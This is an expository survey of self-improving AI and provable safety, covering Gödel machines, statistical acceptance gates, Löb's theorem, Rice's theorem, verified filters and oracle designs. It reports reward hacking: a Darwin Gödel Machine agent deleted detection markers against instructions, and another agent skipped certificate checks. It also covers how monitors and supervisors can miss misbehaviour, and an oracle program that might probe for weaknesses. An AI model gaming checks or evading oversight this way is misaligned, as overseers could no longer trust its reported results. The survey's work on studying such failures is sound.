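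Consistency is also too weak an assumption for a machine that acts in the world, because axioms can be consistent but false. Suppose the environment axioms state that pressing a lever brings the largest possible reward, but the lever actually does nothing. The machine could then prove that it should replace all its software with a program that presses the lever forever.

#### Why nobody has built a useful one

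Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for improvement in general, so a sound gate must miss some improvements. In practice, the computation needed to search for proofs and the lack of suitable axioms are bigger obstacles.

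Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of time. With 20 possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions would get about one part in 10⁶⁵ of the time. In theory, this slows the search by a constant factor, however difficult the problem is. The machine could remove the slowdown by rewriting the searcher, but it would have to find that rewrite with the slow searcher. AI systems that write proofs could help, because the design works with any initial searcher.

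Systems that must justify their own successors would need axioms that imply something useful about an AI system's future success. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Axioms about the hardware could describe every multiplication inside the model, but a proof that the tool helps would also need a description of the tasks the agent will meet. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the main difficulty is getting the right model and then the proof, rather than handling uncertainty, which axioms can express as probabilities.

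### Test scores instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself, but it uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. It starts from one simple coding agent, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

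After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tested tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that was not used in the search, with which the initial agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

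The rule for joining the archive is much weaker than Schmidhuber's, since a new agent can be worse than its parent. This helped the search, because the line of agents that led to the best one included two drops in score. A rule that required improvement at every step would have ended that line at the first drop. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary drop, but only with a proof that later gains would outweigh it.

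A benchmark score measures how an agent did on particular tasks, and even then it can be misleadingly high. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the initial agent scored about 14% on both. Such a drop is expected when a search keeps the agent with the highest of many noisy scores, because that score is often partly luck.

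A search can also improve the score without solving the problem. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop the model from inventing tool results, such as reporting that tests had passed when it had not run them. The agent's code added special markers to the record of each real tool use, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using it. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't, but the scoring still relied on markers in code that the agents could edit.

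Later systems still rely on tests but search differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion, which also counts the value of future rewrites, but it is still estimated from test results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a more recent coding agent of the same type. Test scores can still mislead these systems. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which acceptance scores could rise while correctness by an outside measure fell.

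### Statistical tests with a lifetime error budget

A system that keeps testing candidates will eventually accept a useless one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, then among 100 useless changes at least one will almost certainly pass. Wu and colleagues prevent this by fixing an error budget, δ, for the system's whole life. The *k*th test may wrongly accept a candidate with probability at most

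α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the first test's chance of error is limited to 2.5% and the tenth's to about 0.045%. These limits never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

This guarantee covers a whole sequence of versions. It also works for learned weights, because nobody needs to understand why a candidate does better. It holds only if the system fixes each candidate before drawing fresh test data, the measure of quality stays the same, and the system can't change the evaluator, its access to the data or the record of the remaining budget. Like soundness, the guarantee doesn't ensure any progress.

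In one experiment, a program could adjust the settings of a numerical method. When it accepted changes after only a short screening test, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs. With the error budget, it accepted none in any run but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget.

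In synthetic tests, the error budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% under ordinary testing to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Final performance was lower because the stricter gate also rejected more good changes.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate accepted a change that raised accuracy on separate audit images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate scored 0.43 percentage points higher during development, but the gain disappeared in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the gate rejected it.

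Detecting small improvements takes a lot of evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test, about 370,000 comparisons are enough to detect a one-point improvement at the tenth attempt with 90% reliability, and about 3,700 are enough for a ten-point improvement. More efficient tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated even its best agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks. The amount of evidence required also increases with each attempt. If the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the expected total number of changes the gate accepts is finite.

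Finally, the guarantee applies to an average score, and Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses. The coding agent that learned to skip certificate checks could have passed such a test fairly, because skipping them improved its benchmark score.

### Why a system can't simply trust its successor's proofs

Suppose a system acts only after proving, in some logic T, that the action is safe. One action it could take is to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster.

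A system can't check a smarter successor's future actions one by one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises an argument by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that a system able to predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe the moves would be aimed at winning. The system therefore has to reason about statements such as "every action the successor takes is safe" without knowing what those actions will be.

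This kind of abstract reasoning is often easy. The proof of a verified compiler, for example, covers every program the compiler will ever be given. It is harder here because the successor acts because it has found a proof. To approve the successor, the system seems to need the general principle that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

#### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem applies to any logic T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list:

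If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Suppose a system and its successor both reason in the same formal theory, T. Let φ be "it is safe to turn off the reactor's cooling". If the system can prove that φ is true whenever T proves φ, then by Löb's theorem it can already prove φ. If it can prove the same implication for the safety of every other action, it can prove that each of them is safe too. If it can do so for every statement, including "0 = 1", then T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the system can't prove that everything its successor proves is true.

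The proof of Löb's theorem is short. By a method of Gödel's, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Assuming that T proves □φ → φ, T can also prove each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), since T can prove that it proves line 1.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), since whatever follows from provable statements is provable.
4. □ψ → □φ, since if ψ is provable, then T can prove that it is.
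5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □ψ, since T has just proved ψ.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The theorem also restricts the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber was often asked what stops later rewrites from being destructive, and he answered that the first proof must already take all later rewrites into account. That is correct, but under the theorem the first proof can't rely on the general assumption that the machine's later proofs will be right. The machine can still prove by other means that some rewrites are useful, as in a simple environment where it knows exactly which action brings the reward.

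### Attempts to get around the obstacle

#### Successors with weaker logics

A system can trust a successor whose logic is weaker than its own. From a logic T₀, we can build a stronger logic T₁ by adding the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, then build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. Each version can prove less than its predecessor, and after a hundred steps the system uses T₀, which has no weaker logic below it in the sequence.

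The decline in deductive power doesn't have to go on forever. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) refers to two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of power. The constructions guarantee this minimum, but people want self-improving systems to get stronger.

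Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) implements a related idea in HOL4, the proof assistant behind CakeML. Its method derives φ from "φ is provable", with HOL4 checking each step. The method assumes that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinity so large that ordinary set theory can't prove there is one. With this assumption, a model of HOL4's logic can be constructed within that logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, and the construction ensures that φ means the same inside and outside it.

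This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because "provable" here means provable without assuming the large cardinal exists. The reasoner uses that extra assumption to trust proofs made without it.

With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, Fallenstein and Kumar could also support model polymorphism. Kumar explains in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) that an agent using this technique proves an action safe for an arbitrary, unspecified number of later steps. Kumar's team tried to apply it to agents in Botworld, a small simulated world. They built much of the infrastructure, but Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. AI agents have since made long formal proofs much less work, so it may be worth trying again.

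Another approach is to change the rules for reasoning about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief contain the rules used in the proof above, and so become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

#### Trust in probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The best-known framework for such reasoning is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Its beliefs may contain mistakes, but no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them.

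A logical inductor trusts its future beliefs, roughly in the sense that if it supposes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. It can do this without contradiction because it never has to treat its later beliefs as certain.

This form of trust holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The trust is also in the inductor's own later beliefs, so it doesn't automatically apply to a successor with a different design.

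Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would want to change itself at all. In their terms, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their agents choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. If such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, and the world rewards only outward behaviour, then rewriting itself brings no advantage, because it could have chosen a plan that acts the same way from the start. But because this agent decides everything in advance, it never has to trust a later version of itself.

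Their more realistic agent makes one decision at a time and doesn't know its later actions in advance. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. The theorem assumes that such cases don't arise and that each self-modification can change only one later decision. It also assumes that the agent can estimate how good its best later action will be before it knows what that action is. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

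They call their results mathematical sketches and expect even the next versions to be "woefully unrealistic". Tiling also doesn't show that an agent is safe, since an agent with harmful goals may also have no motive to change them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than its predecessor and still be trustworthy.

#### Interactive proofs

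Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) suggests that each generation of AI should use interactive proofs to check the next. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier sends a series of random challenges to a much stronger prover, and each response reduces the chance that a false claim is accepted.

In Carlson's example, the verifier can't tell red from green, and the prover claims that two wallets have different colours. The verifier puts them behind her back, randomly either swaps them or leaves them in place, and asks which is which. If the wallets look the same to the prover, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in each round. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

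The same method can check claims that the verifier could not work out alone, such as the number of solutions to a huge logical formula. The verifier uses random choices to reduce the claim to simpler and simpler ones. A prover that starts with a false claim has to keep making false claims, and the last one, which is simple enough for the verifier to check directly, will almost certainly be false too.

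This approach deals well with the difference in ability, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's reasoning in general. But it doesn't help people state what to prove. Even the wallet test shows only that the prover can tell the wallets apart, which it might do from a scratch on one of them. For AI safety, people would have to choose a property, express it mathematically and find an interactive proof for it. Carlson calls the resulting argument across generations weak because the field has no precise definition of safety.

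### When a fixed outside checker is enough

The problem of self-trust doesn't arise if a fixed checker outside the system accepts a candidate successor *q* only after checking a proof of S(*q*) in a fixed logic L. The checker never has to infer S(*q*) from another system's claim to have proved it. CryptOpt and the agents that optimise Lean programs already work this way. As with every verified program, people still have to believe that the logic is sound, which the logic itself can't prove.

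For this to work, S should describe only what *q* itself does. If S(*q*) instead means "*q* and all its descendants are safe", and *q* may approve its descendants using its own proofs, then a proof of S(*q*) has to show that *q*'s proofs are trustworthy, and the obstacle returns. With a fixed gate, S can require that *q* behaves acceptably and cannot alter or bypass the gate. The second requirement is an isolation property, like those already proved for seL4. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes a similar restriction, in which the successor may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

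The problem can also return when a successor replaces the checker. A faster checker for the same logic avoids it if L proves that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof in L. This proof compares the two checkers without claiming that L is sound. Milawa's sequence of proof checkers relies on such proofs.

A system that reasons in a consistent logic L cannot use L to prove that everything a stronger logic proves is true, because L would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Someone would have to accept the stronger logic's new axioms for other reasons. This should rarely be necessary for software, because a logic like Lean's already covers most of mathematics, so keeping the logic fixed probably limits a self-improving system very little.

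A system's rules for accepting changes can themselves change even if its logic doesn't. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language that can change its own rules while a program runs, but only if each change comes with a Lean proof. In the working example, a gate requires that existing programs keep their meaning. It accepts a rule that lets a program write (2 3 4) for 2 × 3 × 4, because existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still give the same result. It rejects a rule that doubles every numerical result. The gate's policy can also change, but only through another gate one level up. A small, independent proof checker remains trusted throughout. Amin lists as an open question which combinations of systems and gates can't work together.

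## What no automatic check can guarantee

A fixed outside checker avoids the self-trust problem that Löb's theorem creates, but other theorems limit every automatic check, whether it runs inside or outside the system. People sometimes cite these theorems as evidence that AI systems can never be provably safe. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation.

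### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, such as "sorts every list correctly" or "never outputs a negative number". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case which ones have it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a program can easily check.

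The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for sorting programs and wanted to know whether a program *a* finishes on input *i*. They could write a new program that runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list by insertion sort. The new program sorts correctly exactly when *a* finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the sort. Checking the new program would therefore show whether *a* finishes, which no program can determine in every case.

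Being better than the current version is also a property of a candidate's behavior, so no gate can decide it for every candidate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For any given gate, their proof also provides a specific candidate on which that gate fails.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current version, *p*, outputs 0, so its score is 0. The gate V always halts with a verdict. Now consider a candidate *q* that runs V on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

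- If V accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It scores no better than *p*, so V has accepted a change that isn't an improvement and is not sound.
- If V rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It scores better than *p*, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

V must either accept or reject the candidate, so no gate that always halts is both sound and complete for improvement. The candidate needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior, as long as some programs score higher than others.

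A sound gate would reject *q* and miss an improvement, but it would not install anything harmful. The theorem therefore shows that a gate that never accepts bad changes will sometimes reject good ones, not that a gate must accept bad changes.

#### Search, random gates and hidden gates

Moser and colleagues also prove that no search program can always find an improvement when the proposer offers one, even if it can read the proposer's code. This is a weaker requirement than judging every candidate correctly, and it might be enough for a self-improving system. In their proof, the proposer offers one unusual candidate and then endless copies of *p*. The unusual candidate outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. If the search selects this candidate, it has chosen a program no better than *p*. If it selects anything else or gives up, it has missed the only improvement.

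Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict on any candidate with probability at most 1/3. Another program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, and no such gate can exist. The statistical gate with a lifetime error budget doesn't contradict this, because it may miss any number of improvements.

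Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct *q*, but *q* still exists. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from reviewers' comments. The model covers only computer programs, so the theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, and they provide no evidence that people would make better decisions.

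### What fixed budgets restore

Real evaluations have time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that such limits remove the impossibility. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the search considers a fixed number of candidates, with a time limit for producing each one. The search can then run every candidate for T steps and accept only one whose measured score is better than that of *p*, which it will always find if the candidates it considers include one.

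The earlier trick fails because the whole search takes more than T steps, so a candidate that ran it inside itself would exceed its time limit and score 0. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

This result extends to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the environment has a finite number of possible actions and observations, exactly computable probabilities and rewards, and a limit on the number of steps. Even then, the check may be impractical, because with ten possible observations at each step, an agent can encounter 10²⁰ different histories in 20 steps.

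#### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

The restored guarantee applies to the measured score, which can differ from the one people care about. Consider a system that attempts six tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which each new version speeds up one correct answer and gets another task wrong:

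| Version | Quick correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each meets its criterion. None of the programs refers to the gate or is written to deceive it. Comparing each version with the original doesn't help, because p₃ also beats p₀ by 3 to 0 under the time limit.

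Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit, which would show that the true score had fallen from 6 to 3. They do not establish how fast the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

A proof could reveal the loss without waiting. We can prove from p₀'s code alone that it eventually answers all six tasks correctly, however slowly it runs. If a gate required a proof that each candidate correctly answers every task its predecessor did, it would reject the first update.

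### Why a gate that demands proofs misses improvements

Suppose a gate accepts *q* only if it comes with a valid proof, in a fixed logic, that *q* scores higher than *p*. The gate always halts, because it only has to check the proof it receives. If the logic proves only true statements, the gate is also sound. By the theorem above, it can't be complete, even if proposers could find every proof that exists.

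This can be shown with the earlier score, which depends on whether a program outputs 1. A program *q* that always outputs 1 improves on exactly those programs that score 0. If every such improvement had a proof, a method could determine the score of any program *p* by running *p* while searching through all possible proofs that *q* improves on it. Either *p* would output 1 or the search would find a proof. But Rice's theorem rules out any method that always determines this score, so some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add a finite number of exceptions to the method by hand.

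In this example, the gate can't prove that the old version fails. With a safety property, it may be unable to prove that the new version is safe. For instance, a new version might search for a contradiction in the gate's own logic and send a forbidden message only if it finds one. If the logic is consistent, the program never sends the message. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the logic can't prove its own consistency, so the gate has to reject a harmless program.

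Few people would want to install that program. For ordinary software, a gate is much more likely to reject an improvement because nobody found a proof in time than because no proof exists.

### Can safety be certified to persist?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that under certain assumptions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem again. If the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, then whether a program keeps its safety status after the update is itself a property of the program's behaviour.

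Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be certified to stay safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing. Since general intelligence is supposed to involve open-ended self-modification, a system could not have both generality and lasting certification.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program but still allows a proof about a particular one. Suppose the update rule makes each version output 2 more than the previous one would, and call a program safe if it always returns a number and that number is never 100. The rule meets the theorem's assumptions. For instance, it turns a safe program that always outputs 98 into an unsafe one. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether this rule preserves its safety status. But if the first version always outputs 1, its successors output 3, 5, 7 and so on. Their behaviour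 never stops changing, but a short induction proves that every output is odd, so they are all safe.

The theorem also assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which a sound gate is meant to prevent. If the rule includes a sound gate for S, then S persists by the induction over versions, and nobody has to predict the next candidate. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. That loss is a serious concern, but the theorem doesn't show how large it is.

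#### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having AI systems oversee other AI systems, as some safety proposals do, can't provide a lasting guarantee either. A supervisor weaker than the system it oversees can check only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the unchecked part. A supervisor strong enough to check everything must itself be a general, self-modifying system, and nobody can certify that it will stay reliable. Adding more levels of supervision doesn't solve this, because the top supervisor is always uncertified.

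This is a reasonable objection to supervisors that judge a system by watching it. The paper's theorem about limited verifiers covers those whose verdict depends only on how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs. Like testing, these verifiers can miss faults that appear only on other inputs.

A proof checker, by contrast, reads a proof about the code, so it can be much simpler than the system it checks and doesn't need to modify itself. The regress can therefore stop there, although people still have to rely on the trusted base.

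Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a new version acts without a guarantee if it starts running before its check is complete. A gate can prevent this by holding each candidate back until the check is done, but this causes a delay.

### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns *arbitrary* AI systems. Engineers can start with a few components that have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all guaranteed to have the property.

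One proposal is to build systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so a single pass always ends. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a program can run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and have a "judge" function approve or reject each output. It is therefore decidable whether the network ever produces an output that the judge rejects.

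This exhaustive check is practical only for tiny inputs. An input of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰ possible values, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues mention that a program could instead examine the regions of inputs within which a network behaves linearly, which may take less work.

The fixed input length matters more than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a program takes any number *n*, runs some other program for *n* steps, and gives a forbidden answer if that program has finished by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives the forbidden answer means deciding whether the other program ever finishes. So if inputs can be arbitrarily long, a guarantee that a program halts isn't enough to make such questions decidable.

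An AI agent calls its language model in a loop, which may run forever even though each call ends. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps prevents this. But a judge that examines one output at a time can still miss harm that arises from several outputs together, such as a password sent one character per message.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that limiting the question to finite systems only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Checking one fixed system is possible in principle but can be impractically slow. A self-modifying system might turn into any finite system, and checking a property across all of them is again undecidable, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot.

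The point about slowness is strong, but the one about all possible systems is weaker, because a gate only has to check each candidate when it arrives, not judge every possible successor in advance. Melo and colleagues also note that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, since the check may show that it isn't.

### Do these theorems make provable safety impossible?

Papers disagree about what these results imply. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that Rice's theorem and the obstacle to self-trust limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence".

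The undecidability theorems apply to procedures that must give a correct verdict on every program, but engineers can choose programs they can prove correct and reject the rest. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that a check made before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable rules. The rule "never does anything harmful" is undecidable, but engineers can instead require each program to come with a proof that a particular checker accepts, which is decidable. If the logic is sound, every program that meets this requirement has the property that was proved.

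No compiler can determine for every program whether a type error, such as multiplying a number by a name, will ever occur. Many compilers instead enforce simple rules that prevent these errors but also reject some programs that would have worked. Programmers then rewrite the rejected programs, usually without much trouble.

It is also possible to prove things about general-purpose systems. The seL4 kernel has proven limits on what programs can write, and these hold whatever the programs compute. An AI system running under such a kernel could therefore rewrite itself completely without escaping the limits. But the limits would not guarantee that its advice is good or that its answers are honest.

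Selecting provable programs also helps only if some of them are good enough to use. Some compilers and kernels are both provable and good enough. This is harder to achieve with trained models, because training selects weights for performance, whether or not anyone can prove anything about them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that using another trained model to decide which programs to accept has its own statistical limits.

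### A changing model behind a fixed filter

Developers can avoid proving anything about a model's weights by putting a fixed filter on its outputs, like the one that lets an adding service return only positive numbers. Melo and colleagues propose using the judge as the filter and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default, which works for any model that halts.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more capable version of this for AI agents that improve themselves. A language model writes an agent's program, and each model call in the program has a contract, a formal condition that the answer must meet. A loop requests an answer, checks it against the contract, and reports any failure back to the model. If a fixed number of attempts fail, a fallback program supplies an answer that provably meets the contract. The verifier for the programming language Dafny checks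 that the whole agent meets the user's specification, assuming every contract holds.

One task was to add annotations to Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them correct. Agents sometimes cheat by changing the program itself. The contract requires the answer to differ from the original program only in its annotations, and the fallback returns the original unchanged. In the experiments, the agents never violated their specifications. On a set of Dafny problems, 97.0% of their programs passed the verifier, compared with 86.9% for the best other method.

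The proof holds for every possible setting of the model's weights, so training can continue indefinitely without a new proof. This is a realistic counterexample to the claim that a system must stop changing to have lasting certification. Gumbau Mezquita could fairly answer that the filter makes the system less general, but the only answers it loses are those outside the contract, which nobody wanted here. Banerjee and colleagues found that the constraints improved performance by removing bad agent programs from the search.

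For safety in a broader sense, most of the problem becomes writing the filter's specification. It is easy to check that a program has been left unchanged, but there is still no formal description of good medical advice. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty with their filter is defining the judge. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the contracts and axioms for their library of basic functions are correct, and they report that many programs that meet a specification are safe but nearly useless.

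Filters of this kind also can't enforce some properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, whose violations show up after finitely many steps of a single run. It can't enforce noninterference exactly, because noninterference is defined by comparing several runs. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", but this also blocks harmless messages. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor also can't enforce a rule about events it doesn't observe. A filter that reads only text therefore misses leaks through timing.

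### Restrictions, guarantees and costs

Each restriction in the table makes some guarantee possible, and several can be combined. For example, a system could run behind a fixed filter while a gate requires proofs for changes to the code around its model.

| Restriction | Guarantee it restores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on evaluation time and number of candidates | The search finds an improvement in the measured score if one is among the candidates, and never accepts a false one | The true score can fall while the measured score rises |
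| Occasional evaluation with a much longer time limit | Losses that show up within the longer limit become visible | More computing time, and slower behaviour stays hidden |
| A valid proof with every candidate | Every accepted version has S on all inputs the model covers | The gate misses some improvements, and someone has to find the proofs |
| Only updates already proved to preserve S | S persists without a new proof for each update | Less capacity for self-improvement |
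| No candidate runs until its check is complete | No unchecked version ever acts | Delay |
| Systems that always halt on inputs of a fixed length | A program can decide whether every single output satisfies a given judge | Exhaustive checking is feasible only for tiny inputs |
| Systems built only from proven components and combinations | The property holds by construction | Designs outside the proven set are unavailable |
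| A fixed filter with a verified fallback | Every output meets the contract, whatever the model's weights | The contract must be checkable on each output, and the fallback may be useless |

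## The case for mathematically defined interfaces

SEVerA's contracts put a formal condition on each answer a model gives. Some researchers want to put the same kind of condition on the interfaces of much larger systems. Everything inside such a system, including its code and weights, could then change as long as its behavior at the interface still met the condition.

### Inputs, outputs and a promise

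A mathematically defined interface specifies, in a formal language, every permitted input, every permitted output and how the outputs must relate to the inputs. For a sorting program, the inputs and outputs are lists, and the output must be an ordered rearrangement of the input. A system that runs for years needs a requirement that covers its whole history of inputs and outputs. For example, a garage door might be required to open only after receiving a message signed with the owner's key, and at most once per message.

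Many such guarantees depend on an assumption about the input from the other side of the interface. For example, a routine might be guaranteed to give correct answers only for lists of fewer than a million numbers. The safest interfaces need no such assumptions, so their guarantees hold for every input, including hostile ones.

A sandbox limits only what a program can access, so a medical adviser in a perfect sandbox can still recommend a lethal dose. A content filter checks outputs, but usually with word lists or another learned model, so nobody can state exactly what it lets through. An informal API documents the requests a program accepts and describes the answers in ordinary language, typically with entries such as "Returns the user's messages." The email server that leaked the boss's mail through the order of an employee's messages complied with that description.

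### A machine that answers only mathematical questions

One of the narrowest interfaces belongs to the "math oracle", a proposal from the AI safety community for a system that improves itself but only ever answers questions about mathematics. It works as follows:

1. A question is a mathematical property, such as "*x* divides 8,051 and lies between 1 and 8,051". An answer is an object together with a formal proof that it has the property. A fixed proof checker accepts or rejects the answer.
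2. The designers define an idealised computer. It has no network connection or operators, only a rule for how a program's state changes at each step.
3. The strength of an oracle program *p* is the probability that *p*, running on the idealised computer, gives an acceptable answer within T steps to a question drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
4. People ask the current oracle, which has strength *s*, to find a program that is stronger than *s* and shuts down when it finishes, and to prove both facts.
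5. The oracle answers and switches itself off. If the checker accepts the proof, people start the new program and ask again.

In this design, improving the system is also a mathematical question, so it goes through the same interface as every other question. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because a fixed outside checker examines every answer.

The idealised computer is meant to remove the dangerous incentive to take over more machines. An ordinary problem solver could solve more problems that way, but extra machines don't make an oracle program stronger, because its strength depends only on what it would do in T steps on a computer that exists only in mathematics. According to the proposal, this is not a guarantee, since the easiest strong program to find might be one that probes its surroundings for weaknesses. Its suggested remedy is to give extra credit for early answers, so that a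 program gains nothing by using spare time for something else.

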